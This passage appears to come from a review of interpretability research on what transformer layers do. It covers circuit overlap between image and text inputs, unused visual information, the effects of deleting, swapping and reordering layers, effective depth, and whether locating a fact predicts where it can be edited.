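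They then compared the text and image circuits at three kinds of position. An overlap of 0 means two circuits share no more components than random circuits of the same size. To test whether different components did the same job, they also swapped one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit.

| Position | Overlap | Faithfulness after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The list or picture | About 0% | Falls to the level of random components |
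| The question | 12% | Stays high |
| The final token, where the answer appears | 38% | Stays high |

The important components for the question mostly differ between the image and text versions, even though its wording is identical in both. These components are still interchangeable. Gemma-3's language model was pretrained on both images and text, so joint training doesn't necessarily produce a single circuit for both.

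The overlap figures probably understate how much the circuits share. Image circuits contained 15% of components on average and text circuits 7%, and a circuit of 7 components that lies entirely inside one of 15 has a raw overlap of only 47%. The comparison between the list and the picture is also rougher, because no word corresponds to one particular patch and Nikankin and colleagues therefore ignored position.

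The models were more accurate on text than on images, and the failed exchange suggested that this was because of how they processed the images. Image vectors became more similar to those of the matching text with depth, but they became highly similar only after the model had moved much of their information to later positions. Nikankin and colleagues therefore saved the image vectors from a layer in the second half of the network and put them into a layer in the first half during a second run. This back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text.

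The gain was uneven, with Pixtral improving by 17.8 points on sentiment and the other 14 results averaging about 3.7. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. As a control, they back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their view that extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, but the text prompts also had less room to improve.

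If their explanation is right, the same layer may come late enough for a word to have a useful representation but too early for an image patch to have one.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may call a red traffic light green because it never represented the colour, or because it represented the colour but didn't use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate how common each failure is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

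Veikherman and colleagues' probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline. At each layer, it calculates the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. If "red" outranks six of seven other colours, the score is 0.86. A classifier combines the scores from all layers and classifies whether they support the correct answer, and a second probe tests for evidence of the object itself. When both probes succeed but the model answers wrongly, they count the information as encoded but unused.

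By this measure, unused information accounted for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, they added noise to the object and calculated a lower bound,

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{m}{m_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $m$ is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence and $m_{\text{noise}}$ is that share after the noise. With shares of 15% and 60%, for example, at least 75% of the errors would involve unused information. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They assume that the probe reports missing evidence at least as often when the information is truly absent as when noise has only weakened it.

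The probe's task is also easier than the model's, because the probe receives the object's location and a fixed list of possible answers. "Encoded" here means that a trained classifier can find the information with this help. The model itself may have failed to locate the object.

To test the diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every text token to the object's region at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the claim that some of the information was available but unused. But about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so the results don't establish that better attention would fix most of them.

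Timing could explain why some of the information goes unused. Evidence generally grew stronger towards the upper layers, and in Qwen, evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end. Because the probe combines all layers, it may count evidence that appears too late for the remaining layers to move it to the answer. However, the logit lens is biased towards late layers, and the same information may have been present earlier in another form. Evidence for material was already easy to read in Qwen's early layers, so visual evidence did not all become available at the same layer.

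### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn, without retraining them. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example by running layer 11 before layer 10.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or swapped. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Among the layers in between, swapping two did less damage than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. Belrose and colleagues had found much the same pattern, in which deleting the first layer was very harmful but deleting any other had almost no effect.

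The residual stream makes this robustness less surprising, because deleting a layer removes only what that layer would have added. The first layer is an exception because all later layers depend on what it adds. In Pythia, the first layer's MLP receives only the current token, and Lad and colleagues regard the layer as an extension of the input vectors.

Vision networks behave similarly. ResNets also add each block's output to its input. Veit and colleagues (2016), cited by Belrose and colleagues, found that ResNets tolerate losing most layers but depend heavily on the first. Convolutional networks without these connections do not tolerate losing layers. Lad and colleagues report that their results match those of Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) for vision transformers. The middle layers therefore seem to be robust because of the architecture rather than because of language.

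### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Position | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens is strongest; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
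| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at a relative depth of about 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

In ensembling, many neurons each contribute to the prediction of the next token. In one test, probes predicted whether the next token would be "ing". A probe on several neurons did better than a probe on any one of them, as we would expect if the neurons contribute jointly. If many components contribute to a prediction, removing one layer should do little harm.

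Deleting layers provides good evidence that the ends of the network differ from the middle, but it can't distinguish the two middle stages, since removing a layer from either does little damage. The evidence for a boundary between them comes mostly from the logit lens and counts of neuron types. The logit lens may understate the progress made in earlier layers. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and say that several stages can occur at once.

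### Running the middle layers in a different order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered a whole block of middle layers in Llama 2 and BERT. They skipped the block, reversed or shuffled the order of its layers, ran the layers in parallel, or replaced each one with a copy of the centre layer.

Replacing middle layers with copies did the most damage, followed by removing them, reversing their order, and shuffling them. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though the model can manage without some of them. Because reordering did less harm than removal, a layer can evidently still contribute when its input comes from a layer that doesn't normally precede it. Pythia-6.9B was more sensitive to order than Llama 2 or Mistral-7B, so tolerance for reordering varies between models.

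Running layers in parallel did more harm than reversing them, but order may not be the only reason. Sun and colleagues gave every layer the same input $h$ and averaged the outputs. If $F_k(h)$ is what layer $k$ adds and there are $M$ layers, the result is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big[h + F_k(h)\big] = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}F_k(h).$$

Normally the layers' additions accumulate, but here the model divides their sum by $M$, the number of parallel layers, so with ten layers each contributes only a tenth of its usual amount. Sending the result through the parallel layers three times improved performance, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, but dividing by $M$ would produce the same pattern.

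Layer order mattered most for mathematics and abstract reasoning, while performance on commonsense tasks declined more slowly. In one word problem, the parallel version of Llama 2 set up the calculations correctly but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. An average over many benchmarks can hide these differences between tasks.

### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

A model that tolerates a missing layer might still use its layers to build up a calculation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this by skipping one layer and measuring how much the contributions of later layers changed. If layer $l$ normally adds $u_l$ and adds $\bar{u}_l$ after the skip, the relative change is

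$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l\rVert_2}{\lVert u_l\rVert_2}.$$

A contribution that changes from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 1)$ has a relative change of $3/5 = 0.6$.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but still changed the prediction for the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines that prediction and that its layers work fairly independently.

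Csordás and colleagues find that late layers matter for the current prediction, while Lad and colleagues find only small losses from deletion. These results may differ because Csordás and colleagues record the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, whereas Lad and colleagues average over a million tokens. A layer that is crucial for one token in a thousand would look important by the first measure and almost useless by the second.

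Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model made almost no difference, except for a few at the top. This could help explain the results for images, because image tokens come before the question. The study covered only text, but if adapter models work the same way, changes that the second half makes to image tokens will rarely affect the answer.

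The layers that mattered were about the same for easy and difficult mathematics questions, and for questions that required different numbers of reasoning steps, so the model did not use more of its depth on harder problems. The tests used only 20 examples per level. Small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture does not rule this out.

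Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. This result is also some of the best evidence that it makes sense to compare models by relative depth, at least within one family.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. It again found that models underused their later layers, but said that researchers still need better-validated measures of effective depth.

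### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that if patching shows a fact passes through a particular layer, that layer is the natural place to change it. The test covered 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, completed correctly. For each fact, they used patching to measure the effect of restoring each layer's MLP, then applied an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, such as placing a Spanish university in Sweden.

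The layer where patching located a fact did not predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the correlation between the patching result and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left far more variation for patching to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

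Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them do, so an edit at one layer could override what the others contribute. They found this surprising because earlier work had shown that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. Later experiments by Lad and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues weaken that reason for surprise, since they found that the middle layers tolerate considerable rearrangement. These experiments don't prove the explanation, because moving a layer is different from writing a new fact into it.

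Patching can still correctly identify where information flows in the unedited model, but the layer it identifies is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

### Which claims about layers survive

Interventions strongly support a special role for the first layer, for both text and images. The evidence for the last layer is more mixed, since GPT-2 still worked after a swap that broke Pythia. Interventions also support a broad division between the two halves of a language model, because changes to earlier tokens matter much more in the first half. This division concerns when information can still reach the output, and it could hold even if early layers weren't perceptual or late ones weren't abstract.

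The evidence is weaker for more precise maps of what each layer does. A probe's accuracy can peak at a layer that doesn't use the property it detects, and patching can show that one layer affects the property without ruling out that others could control it too. Networks' tolerance for shuffled layers is also evidence that the middle layers don't form a strict pipeline, except perhaps for tasks such as arithmetic.

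The idea that late layers handle language regardless of input modality is partly right for adapter models. The text and image circuits can replace each other at token positions near the answer, even where their components differ, but not at the image tokens, although those tokens are already inside the language model.
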